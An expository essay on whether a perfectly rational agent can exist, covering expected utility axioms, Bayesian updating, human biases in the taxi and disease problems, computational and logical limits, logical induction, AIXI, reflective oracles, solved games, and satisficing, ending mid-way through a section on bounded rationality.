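# Perfect rationality as an idealisation: whether an error-free reasoner can be built, and what removing biases would cost

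## What is a perfectly rational agent supposed to be?

In decision theory and economics, a perfectly rational agent is an imaginary reasoner that always picks the option with the highest expected utility given its evidence. Expected utility is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Thinking takes this agent no time or effort. Economists usually call it *homo economicus* and have used versions of it since John Stuart Mill sketched one in 1844. No human being matches the description, but philosophers use it to spell out what anyone ought to believe and choose, and psychologists compare the people in their experiments with it.

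*Rethinking Rationality* (Pothos and Pleskac, 2022) traces the idea of a perfectly rational agent to gambling, and to the work of Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat in 1654. For them, a rational gambler maximised expected value, which in practice meant money. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli argued that a rational chooser should instead weigh utility, which is how much the money is worth to the person who gets it. His example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, so a rich man does well to buy it for 9,000, but a pauper does not. Since both men face the same prizes at the same odds, a ducat must be worth more to the pauper than to the rich man.

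The same encyclopedia entry gives a more everyday example, about whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with free hands has utility 10, staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, and getting wet has utility 0. Taking the umbrella leads to the same outcome in any weather, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the rational agent takes the umbrella.

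If the three outcomes keep their order but their numbers change to 4, 2 and 8, taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. A ranking from best to worst is therefore not enough to apply the theory, which also requires numbers for how far apart the outcomes are. This raises the question of where such numbers could come from.

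### From preferences to numbers

On the standard account, an agent's utilities come from its own preferences, in particular its preferences among gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination. This person is offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and the odds are adjusted until they are indifferent. If that happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The end points are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok moves to 4 and the scale still represents the same preferences.

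This procedure assumes that the person values a lottery at its expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that one can start from more basic assumptions, a few conditions on preference that do not mention utility. A "prospect" here is any list of outcomes with their probabilities.

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
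- Transitivity: an agent that finds P at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as R, also finds P at least as good as R.
- Continuity, or the Archimedean axiom: if Q lies between P and R in the agent's ranking, there is some mixture of P and R that the agent finds exactly as good as Q. No outcome is so good or so bad that the odds stop mattering.
- Independence: if the agent finds P at least as good as Q, then mixing each of them with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, leaves that preference as it was.

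The theorem is that if an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent finds one prospect at least as good as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. These utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Decision theorists call preferences coherent when they can be represented this way.

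The utilities in the theorem summarise the agent's pattern of preferences. They don't measure a quantity in the agent's mind or explain why the agent likes Cardiff. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory*, maximising expected utility is a way of assessing choices, whatever procedure produced them, and a rational agent need only choose as if it were maximising, without doing the calculation.

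Not all philosophers accept that rationality requires these axioms. Completeness is the easiest to doubt. It hardly seems irrational to have no answer when asked whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty. Most decision theorists require only that the gaps in a person's preferences could be filled without breaking the other axioms. Transitivity is more strongly defended, partly because a trader could in principle drain money from someone whose preferences run in a circle. Even so, a person might compare one pair of cars by speed, the next by safety and the last by looks, and have a reason for each preference even though together they form a circle. Independence has lost the most support as a description of how people choose, and several rival theories drop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*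 (2022), a companion entry on these rivals, still calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning rationality in the pursuit of one's ends.

### Credences, evidence and logic

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent knows the odds, as a roulette player does, but in most decisions the odds are not given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the approach to agents that have to supply the probabilities themselves. These probabilities represent the agent's credences, its degrees of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The credences of a perfectly rational agent obey the axioms of probability. A person who is 0.7 confident that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 confident that it will not violates these axioms, because the two credences should add up to 1.

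Evidence changes credences, and the agent changes them by Bayes' rule. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

The agent multiplies its earlier credence in a hypothesis H by how strongly it would expect the evidence E if H were true, then divides by how strongly it expected E overall. When it learns E, it adopts the result as its new credence in H. Evidence that was likely given H but otherwise surprising raises the credence a lot, though the new credence always depends on the earlier one.

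Some philosophers require still more of an ideal agent. Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* lists norms that actual humans arguably cannot satisfy, including infinitely precise credences, instant updating and logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one believes. Logical omniscience comes with the probability axioms, which give every logical truth a probability of 1, however long its proof. An agent with coherent credences must therefore be as certain of a difficult theorem as of "it will rain or it will not".

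Savage himself raised this problem in a 1967 draft, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reproduces. He imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected, but could not prove, that the attempt would end in paradox. The political scientist and economist Herbert Simon had already proposed "bounded rationality", a conception of rationality for agents with limited information and computing power.

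### Ignorant, perhaps, and not necessarily selfish

Logical omniscience is different from omniscience about the world. A perfectly rational agent can be ignorant of almost everything and wrong about many things. If the chance of rain, given its evidence, is one in a hundred, leaving its umbrella at home is not a mistake, even if it then rains. Textbook descriptions of economic man often blur this distinction by also assuming complete information about the options and perfect foresight of the consequences. These assumptions are convenient in some economic models, but perfect rationality in the sense used here does not require them.

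Carr argues that rationality could not require you to know every truth. Suppose a proposition is true but you are unsure of it. A rule requiring you to believe all actual truths would require you to believe the proposition, and also to believe that you are unsure of it, since that is also true. But once you believe the proposition, you are no longer unsure of it, so the second belief is false.

A perfectly rational agent need not be selfish either. The axioms constrain how an agent's preferences fit together but don't restrict what those preferences are for. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners, or who would die to save a child, can satisfy all the axioms. Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians took utility to be pleasure or happiness, and the word still has that connotation, but contemporary decision theorists mostly use it only as a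 measure of preference.

Confusing rationality with self-interest can lead people to misread experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. A self-interested responder who maximises payoff accepts any offer above zero. Humans sometimes act on fairness instead, while chimpanzees, as Pothos and Pleskac point out, have in some experiments behaved just as the self-interested model predicts. But the model assumes something about what the players want, and a person who cares about fairness and turns down an insulting offer may still be maximising expected utility. It would therefore be odd to conclude from these results that the chimpanzees were more rational.

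### A standard, a description and a piece of advice

The same equations can be used to describe people, judge them or advise them. A descriptive theory explains or predicts people's actual judgements and choices. A normative theory gives the standard for evaluating those judgements and choices. A prescriptive theory sets out what a particular kind of agent should do, given that standard and the agent's abilities.

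*Bounded Rationality* uses arithmetic to illustrate the difference between normative, descriptive and prescriptive accounts. Peano's axioms, the formal rules from which the truths of ordinary arithmetic follow, are the normative standard. A psychologist's account of how children add is descriptive, and it includes their wrong answers. A school curriculum is prescriptive. It aims at the same standard for everybody but teaches children differently from adults. Peano's axioms are unsuitable for teaching a six-year-old, but that doesn't make them a worse standard for arithmetic.

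Expected utility theory has been used both as a standard for rational choice and as a description of how people choose, which explains a fair amount of the disagreement over it. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, held that the modern theory of choice under risk began as a normative model of an idealised decision maker and was never meant to describe real people. Classical economics nevertheless often used it to describe or predict what people do. A failed prediction counts against the theory as a description, but may leave it intact as a standard, just as pupils' wrong sums don't refute arithmetic.

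"Idealised" also has two meanings. In physics, an idealisation is a simplifying assumption, such as the frictionless plane, and does not imply that planes ought to be frictionless. In ethics or sport, an ideal is a standard of perfection. Carr holds that the perfectly rational believer is an idealisation in both senses, because leaving out the limits of memory and speed makes the subject easier to study and also describes how a believer ought to be. The second claim is contentious, since someone can find the agent useful as a model, like the frictionless plane, and still deny that people are deficient for not resembling it.

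### How far people are from it

People fall short of the ideal on problems small enough to solve on paper. *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) gives this version of one of the best known. A cab was involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness identified the cab as Blue, and a court test under the same conditions found that the witness names each colour correctly 80% of the time. How probable is it that the cab was Blue?

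Bayes' rule needs the two ways in which the witness could come to say "Blue". The cab was Blue and the witness got it right: 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12. Or the cab was Green and the witness got it wrong: 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17. The probability that the cab was Blue is the share of the first in the total:

0.15 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.29 = 12/29, or about 0.41

So the cab was more likely Green, even though the witness said it was Blue. There are so many Green cabs that those mistaken for Blue outnumber the Blue cabs identified correctly.

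Most people give a very different answer. The median and most common response is 0.8, the reliability of the witness. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, ran the problem with the colours swapped and got the same median; 36% of her subjects answered exactly 80%, and only about one in ten came close to 41%. The pattern held when she changed the order of the information, the proportion of cabs and the reliability of the witness. In an earlier experiment she describes, subjects chose among reasoned statements about which information mattered. Half picked the statement that only the witness counted, even though another correctly explained why both items did, so the error is not a matter of overlooking a line in the text.

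People can use base rates, the psychologists' term for background frequencies such as the share of Blue cabs. When Tversky and Kahneman left the witness out, almost everyone answered 15%. When they replaced the share of cabs with a share of accidents (two companies of equal size, with Green cabs in 85% of the accidents), the median answer fell to 0.60, though the calculation and the correct answer stayed the same. Their explanation is that the accident figures suggest a cause, reckless Green drivers, while the size of a fleet does not. The figure of 0.41 also depends on the assumption that a company's share of the cabs is the right starting credence that its cab was in this accident.

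The taxi problem tests credences, while a problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) tests preferences. Respondents were told that an unusual disease was expected to kill 600 people and were asked to choose between two programmes for fighting it. For one group of 152, the first programme would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure option. A second group of 155 was given the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

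Saving 200 out of 600 people and losing 400 out of 600 are the same outcome. Expected utility theory permits either choice, since an agent may avoid or accept risks with lives, but it does not permit a preference that depends on the wording. Tversky and Kahneman treat independence from wording as an elementary requirement of rational choice. They found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

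Psychologists and philosophers dispute whether the majority went wrong in either problem. Calling an answer an error requires a reason to hold people to the standard. Pothos and Pleskac doubt that consistency is reason enough, because there is little evidence that the incoherence people actually show leaves them worse off.

Different people answered the two versions of the disease problem, so no individual was caught in a reversal. Another problem in the same article avoids this limitation by having each of 150 respondents make two choices side by side. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most popular pair, chosen by 73%, was the sure gain with the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, chosen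 by only 3%, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either outcome. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the two pairs already combined, all of them chose the better one.

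## Could a perfectly rational agent be built?

A perfectly rational agent, in the literal sense, cannot be built. By definition, it picks the best option at every moment, with no delay for thinking. But picking an option takes computation, and computation takes time on any physical machine. Russell and Subramanian conclude in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments.

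We could drop the requirement that the machine choose instantly. Russell and Subramanian call a machine calculatively rational if it eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started thinking. According to them, a chess program can meet this definition and still take 10^50 times too long to move. A chess position doesn't change while the program thinks, but a driver's situation does, so working out the right moment to brake is useless if it takes until after the crash.

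A machine that could work indefinitely would still face other obstacles. Some arise only from limited computing power, so a large enough computer could overcome them. Others apply to any computer, however large, and a few come from the definition of perfect rationality.

### Too many combinations

An agent with coherent credences needs more than one number per proposition. Suppose there are three propositions, that it will rain, that the train will be late and that the shop will be open. They can be true or false in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and the agent needs a probability for each combination to work out, say, how likely the train is to be late on a rainy day when the shop is shut. The eight probabilities add up to 1, so any seven determine the eighth.

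For n propositions, the agent needs 2^n − 1 numbers. For 30 propositions that is 1,073,741,823 numbers, which a laptop can store. For 300 it is about 2 × 10^90, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms to store them in. Erasing a bit of memory at room temperature also releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat, a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Erasing one bit for each of the 2 × 10^90 numbers would therefore take more than 10^22 times the energy contained in the mass of the Sun.

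If each proposition depends directly on only a few others, most of the numbers are redundant, and a Bayesian network can leave them out. A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each proposition and arrows running into it from the propositions it directly depends on, called its "parents". For each node, the network stores only the probability of that proposition given each combination of its parents' truth values. Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete combination of truth values. If none of the 300 propositions has more than three parents, each needs at most 2^3 = 8 numbers, and the whole network needs at most 2,400.

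This solves the storage problem, but the agent still has to compute answers from the network, such as the probability of a disease given a set of symptoms. Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that computing such probabilities exactly is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Those problems include many puzzles and scheduling problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. In the worst case, the known algorithms take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

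*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains the proof, which encodes a logic puzzle called satisfiability in a network. The puzzle is to find out whether some assignment of true and false to the letters of a formula makes the formula true. In the network, each letter is a fair coin toss, and further nodes work out whether each part of the formula holds. The last node is true when the whole formula is, so the probability that it is true equals the fraction of assignments that make the formula true. If that probability is above zero, the puzzle has a solution. Any program that could quickly compute probabilities in every network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle.

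Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that guaranteeing even approximate answers is NP-hard. Kwisthout, in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that the proof needs only one piece of evidence and at most three arrows into any node. Unless all NP problems have fast solutions, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within any fixed margin smaller than 1/2 on every such network. A program that always answers 0.5 is never wrong by more than 1/2, so it is hard to guarantee better accuracy than even this useless program provides.

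The evidence causes the difficulty. Without evidence, a program can quickly get a good estimate of the proposition's probability by simulating the network many times and counting how often it comes out true. To account for evidence this way, the program has to discard every run in which the evidence did not occur. If the evidence had a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, the program would discard almost every run.

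These worst-case results show that no fast method works for every network, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. They do not show that any particular network is hard. Exact inference is fast when the network is close enough to a tree and each variable has few possible values. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, tie their hardness result to networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. Nodes with such probabilities behave almost like logic gates, so a network can encode a logic puzzle. When the probabilities are less extreme and there are few pieces of evidence, a randomised algorithm can approximate the answer efficiently.

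Cognitive scientists who model the mind as Bayesian often respond to the hardness results by saying that the brain approximates. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, object that this does not make the problem tractable. For example, finding the most probable explanation for a set of observations is NP-hard, and so is finding one nearly as probable, or even one whose probability reaches some fixed threshold. They argue that approximation programs often run fast in practice because people try them on problems that happen to be easy. A modeller who claims that the brain can do the computation should therefore say which restricted class of problems the brain faces and show that this class is tractable. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes*, asks what it means for a mind to approximate one computation by carrying out another,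 and finds problems with each of three interpretations.

Restricting the problems is reasonable for a psychologist studying how people handle the ones they actually meet. It doesn't help a perfectly rational agent, which has to get the right answer whatever the evidence. Still, the obstacle here is the amount of computation. The calculations are finite, so a large enough machine would finish them, given enough time.

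### The digit of π

Savage's person betting on a remote digit of π also faces a finite calculation, since programs can compute any digit. But a logically omniscient agent has no doubt about the digit even before calculating it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A coherent agent must be certain of this claim if it is true and certain of its negation if it is false, so it cannot have a credence of 0.1, which any sensible person would have before doing the calculation.

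This is why expected utility theory can't be used to weigh the prize against the cost of computing. The theory works well for deciding whether information is worth its cost when the information comes from the world. A farmer deciding whether to pay for a weather forecast can compare how well she expects to do with and without it. But an agent with coherent credences is already certain of the right digit. Computing the digit could not improve the agent's bet, so the calculation has no value under the theory, which therefore can't describe someone for whom it would be worth ten dollars but not twenty.

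The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on bounded rationality reports several replies to Savage. In 1983, the statistician I. J. Good proposed imagining an accomplice who knows the digit and gives you only partial information about it. You can then be coherently uncertain about what the accomplice knows, because your uncertainty is now about a person. Mark Schervish and colleagues keep logical omniscience as the standard but measure how incoherent an agent is, which distinguishes slightly incoherent reasoners from severely incoherent ones. Bruno de Finetti would have limited credences to matters that a finite procedure can verify, which may rule out much of scientific theory.

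If the agent has credences about arithmetic in general, the amount of computation required is no longer the only obstacle. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) ask whether any program could compute such credences. They first consider an agent that assigns probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. No arithmetical formula can define this agent's credences, so no program can compute them. If such a formula existed, "sentence x has probability 1" would define truth in arithmetic, and the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula can do that.

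A weaker standard requires the agent to be certain only of what can be proved from the standard axioms of arithmetic, and its other credences must obey the probability axioms. Such credences exist, but no program computes them. Suppose a program could estimate them to within 1/4. It could then sort all arithmetical sentences into two groups, those with an estimate above one half and the rest. Every provable sentence would be in the first group and every refutable one in the second. A strengthened form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can do this.

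The best agent Mercier and colleagues find is limit-computable. For any sentence, a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right credence, but nobody can tell at any stage how close the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They consider this no more useful to finite beings than a credence that can't be defined at all. Logical omniscience about arithmetic is therefore impossible for any agent that runs a program, however fast its hardware.

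### Coherent in the end

Garrabrant and colleagues look for a weaker standard that a program could meet. They treat the reasoner's credences as prices in a stock market. Each logical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A credence of 0.5 means the reasoner will buy or sell the share at 50 cents. A slow process of deduction keeps proving theorems, while traders try to profit from mispriced shares.

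The traditional argument for coherent credences is that nobody should be able to construct a Dutch book against you, meaning a set of bets on which you are certain to lose. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no efficient trader can make unlimited winnings from the reasoner while risking a finite amount. A trader is efficient if the time needed to compute its strategy grows at most polynomially with the number of days. A reasoner whose prices meet this condition is called a logical inductor.

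The main result is that a program can do this. Roughly, it runs through a growing list of possible traders, caps what each can lose, and merges them into a single trading firm. Each day it looks for prices at which the firm can make at most a tiny profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Much of what we would want from a reasoner follows from this one condition. Suppose a program would take years to run on the input 7, and its output might be 0 or 1. Long before anyone can check the output, a logical inductor can learn that "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" exclude each other, and keep their probabilities from adding up to more than about 1. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, it also learns to give about 10% to the claim that a given late digit is a 7, which is the credence Savage's bettor wanted but the probability axioms forbid.

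As time goes to infinity, a logical inductor's credences converge to values that obey the probability axioms, but on any particular day the credences may violate them. The limiting credences are limit-computable, like the ones Mercier and colleagues describe, and have the same drawback. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their bounds on the speed of convergence are poor. They also call the algorithm impractical and point out that it makes no decisions, including about what to think about next. Savage's bettor could therefore use it to get a sensible credence about the digit, but not to decide whether to compute it.

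### An agent for every computable world

The best-known mathematical description of a complete agent, one that both learns and acts, is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It combines expected utility with a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. In each round, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

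1. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards in response to its actions. Any environment that follows computable rules is on this list.
2. It gives each program a starting weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for more.
3. It discards every program that would have produced something different from what it has seen so far. The survivors keep their relative weights, which is what Bayes' rule requires.
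4. It plans ahead by a procedure called expectimax. It imagines every sequence of actions and responses up to some horizon and works backwards from the end. Wherever the environment responds, it takes the weighted average over the surviving programs. Wherever it has a choice itself, it takes the best option. It then performs the first action of the best plan.

For example, suppose that only two programs are left, of 10 and 12 bits, and that two rounds remain. In the first program's world, the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing, while in the second program's world the rewards are reversed. The programs' weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−12), a ratio of 4 to 1, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Whichever lever AIXI pulls first, it learns from the result which world it is in and can then collect 1 in the second round. The expected total reward is 0.8 + 1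 = 1.8 for pulling left first and 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 for pulling right first, so AIXI pulls left. This planning step takes into account how AIXI would use the information it is about to get, which in other problems can make it worth giving up reward now to learn something.

No computer can run AIXI. Its third step requires knowing what every program outputs, but some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify them all. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI isn't even limit-computable, meaning that no program can keep revising its guess about AIXI's next action and be sure to settle on the right one. This is because, when two actions might be exactly equal in value, a program can approximate their values ever more closely without ever finding out which is higher. Leike and Hutter also showed that the agent becomes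 limit-computable if it may choose any action whose value is within some fixed small margin of the best. Hutter also described a computable version, limited to programs of a certain length and running time, but each extra bit of permitted length doubles the computation needed for each action.

A second paper by Leike and Hutter from the same year, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, raises a different difficulty. A program's length depends on the programming language, and AIXI's definition doesn't specify one. For prediction alone this matters little in the long run, because the evidence eventually outweighs the starting weights. But an agent that acts also decides which evidence it sees. Leike and Hutter construct a language in which the shortest programs describe a world where any departure from some chosen routine leads to zero reward forever. An AIXI that starts with these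 weights sticks to the routine as long as the routine yields enough reward, so it never discovers that departing from it wouldn't have that result.

This agent makes no error by the standard of expected utility. It updates by Bayes' rule and picks the best action given its credences. A second AIXI with a more sensible language would do the same and get much more reward. Leike and Hutter also considered a weaker test, which a way of acting passes if no other does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. They proved that every way of acting passes, so the test can't tell the two agents apart. Perfect rationality therefore doesn't determine which agent to build. Even someone with a machine that could run AIXI would still have to choose its starting credences.

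### Knowing one's own mind

AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable. It can therefore never consider the hypothesis that the world contains another AIXI or a copy of itself. A perfectly rational agent ought to be able to think about itself, so this is a problem with the definition that more computing power would not solve.

An agent that always knows its own credences has no right credence to give the sentence "My credence in this sentence is below one half." If its credence is below one half, say 0.3, the sentence is true and the agent can see that it is, so its credence ought to be 1. If its credence is one half or higher, the sentence is false and the agent can see that too, so its credence ought to be 0, which would make the sentence true again.

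The puzzle can also arise without a self-referential sentence. A lamp could be connected to a perfect brain scanner that lights it exactly when your credence that it is lit is below one half. You can't see the lamp, but you know how the device works. If you also know your own credence, you can work out whether the lamp is lit, and the answer will always conflict with that credence.

Michael Caie argued in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) that a rational agent should sometimes violate the probability axioms in such cases. His argument is based on accuracy. Let x be the agent's credence in the sentence and y its credence in the negation. The agent's score is the sum of the squared differences between these credences and the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false), so a lower score is better.

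- If x is below 1/2, the sentence is true. The score is (1 − x)² + y², which is always more than 1/4.
- If x is 1/2 or more, the sentence is false. The score is x² + (1 − y)², which is lowest at x = 1/2 and y = 1, where it equals 1/4.

The most accurate agent is therefore half confident in the sentence and fully confident in its negation. These credences add up to 1.5, but coherence requires them to add up to 1. A coherent agent does best with a credence of 1/2 in each, which scores 1/2.

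Catrin Campbell-Moore replied in 2015 that this way of scoring has consequences too strange to accept. For example, Caie's agent gives the sentence a credence of 1/2, but the most accurate credence in "my credence in that sentence is below one half" is 0. The agent therefore has to give different credences to two claims it knows are equivalent. Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, also from 2015, develops an alternative in which some sentences have a range of probabilities instead of a single number. This avoids the contradiction, but the agent no longer has the precise credence in everything that the standard picture assumes.

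A logical inductor avoids the puzzle because its knowledge of its own credences is never perfectly precise. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its credences in a series of such sentences, one for each day, converge to the threshold of one half. No efficient trader can then profit by working out which side of the threshold the day's price is on. A perfectly rational agent cannot avoid the puzzle this way. If it must have precise, coherent credences and know exactly what they are, the requirements contradict each other, and faster hardware would not remove the contradiction.

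### Agents that predict each other

Two agents can produce the same circle between them. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they don't. If each could predict the other's choice with certainty, the first would match the second's choice and the second would choose the opposite of the first's, which is impossible. The standard solution in game theory is for both to choose at random, with equal chances. This solution specifies how each player should act once it has the right expectations about the other, but not how two reasoners would arrive at those expectations by learning.

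In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in a repeated game will learn to predict each other, provided that each gives some positive probability to what the others actually do, a condition known as a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because a player's best response to its uncertainty over a given set of strategies is usually a more complicated strategy outside that set. If we add that strategy to the set, the best responses change again. AIXI is an extreme case, since it considers every computable environment, and only those, but is itself uncomputable. Two AIXIs facing each other would therefore each have ruled out the other's actual strategy from the start.

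Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a solution in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", and the program may itself consult the oracle. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so the random answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that there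 is an oracle that answers consistently for all such programs.

Agents with access to the same reflective oracle can reason about each other without circularity. In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this to construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses for a player who is uncertain which strategies in the set the others are using. A 2025 paper by Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, develops this into a general solution of Kalai and Lehrer's problem. When the players know the rules of a repeated game, their predictions of each other's play converge on the truth. When they don't know the rules, ordinary Bayesian planning may explore too little, so the paper uses agents that from time to time draw a hypothesis at random according to their credences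 and act for a while as if it were true. These agents converge to an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by changing its strategy alone.

So perfectly rational agents that model each other are consistent, which was in doubt. They still can't be built exactly, because a reflective oracle is only limit-computable. There are also many reflective oracles, which settle ties in different ways, and the agents have to share one. This assumes that they have already agreed on how to settle ties.

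A limited reasoner needs a way to estimate what another reasoner will do before it can prove anything about that reasoner. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests logical induction, in which the sentence "my opponent will cooperate" would be traded like any other. The reasoner then has a credence in cooperation that it can revise while still looking for a proof.

### Where flawless play exists

Flawless choice is possible in some small closed worlds, such as the game of checkers (draughts on an eight-by-eight board). Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that neither side can force a win, and a program that uses their proof can never lose. The game has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. The team began computing in 1989 and used up to 200 computers at a time. They worked backwards from the end of the game to find the correct result for all of the roughly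 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. They then searched forwards from the opening until every line that mattered for the proof reached one of these positions.

Poker is harder to solve because the players can't see each other's cards. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling and colleagues, 2015) covers a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, in which a player can face about 3 × 10^14 different decisions. The program played against itself, recorded how much better each alternative choice would have done, and shifted towards the choices that would have done better. Its average strategy gradually approached an equilibrium. The computation took about 900 years of processor time, spread over thousands of processors. The final strategy is not quite flawless, but even an opponent who knew it completely and responded perfectly could win less than a thousandth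 of the large opening bet per hand on average. A lifetime of play would not be enough for someone to be confident of having an edge that small.

Both solutions depend on conditions that rarely hold elsewhere. The rules are complete and known in advance, the number of possible positions is finite, and the only goal is to win. The programmers did most of the thinking before the game began, leaving the program little to do during play. The checkers proof also covers only what is needed from the starting position, so it may not cover an unusual mid-game position that someone sets up.

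Even within the game, flawless play isn't the same as perfect rationality. The solutions guarantee a result against the best possible opponent, while a perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility against the opponent it actually has. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time, and no opponent can beat it on average. It only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, whereas an agent that has noticed the habit plays paper and wins every round. Similarly, the checkers proof treats all drawing moves as equal, though one of them may set a trap that a beginner would fall into. To choose that move for the right reason, the program would need credences about how the beginner thinks, which the proof doesn't contain.

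## What is the best a limited reasoner can do?

Outside solved games like checkers, a reasoner usually has to act before it can work out which action is best. Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality starts from this fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon estimated that analysing chess exhaustively would involve more positions than there are molecules in the universe, and he saw no reason to expect everyday problems to be easier.

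### Good enough

Simon's best-known proposal is satisficing. The chooser sets an aspiration level, the least it will accept, then looks at the options one by one and takes the first that reaches this level. It doesn't need to know all the options in advance or compare them with each other.

Suppose a tenant is looking for a flat. Flats range in quality from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and we deduct 2 points for the time and trouble of each viewing. If the tenant accepts anything above 50, the search takes two viewings on average and ends with a flat worth 75 on average, leaving 71 after the deductions. If the tenant holds out for 95, the average flat is worth 97.5 but takes twenty viewings to find, leaving 57.5. The best aspiration level is 80, which takes five viewings on average and yields a flat worth 90, leaving 80. If the tenant has already found a flat worth 80, one more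 viewing has a one-in-five chance of turning up a better one, by 10 points on average. The expected gain is therefore 2 points, which equals the deduction for the viewing.

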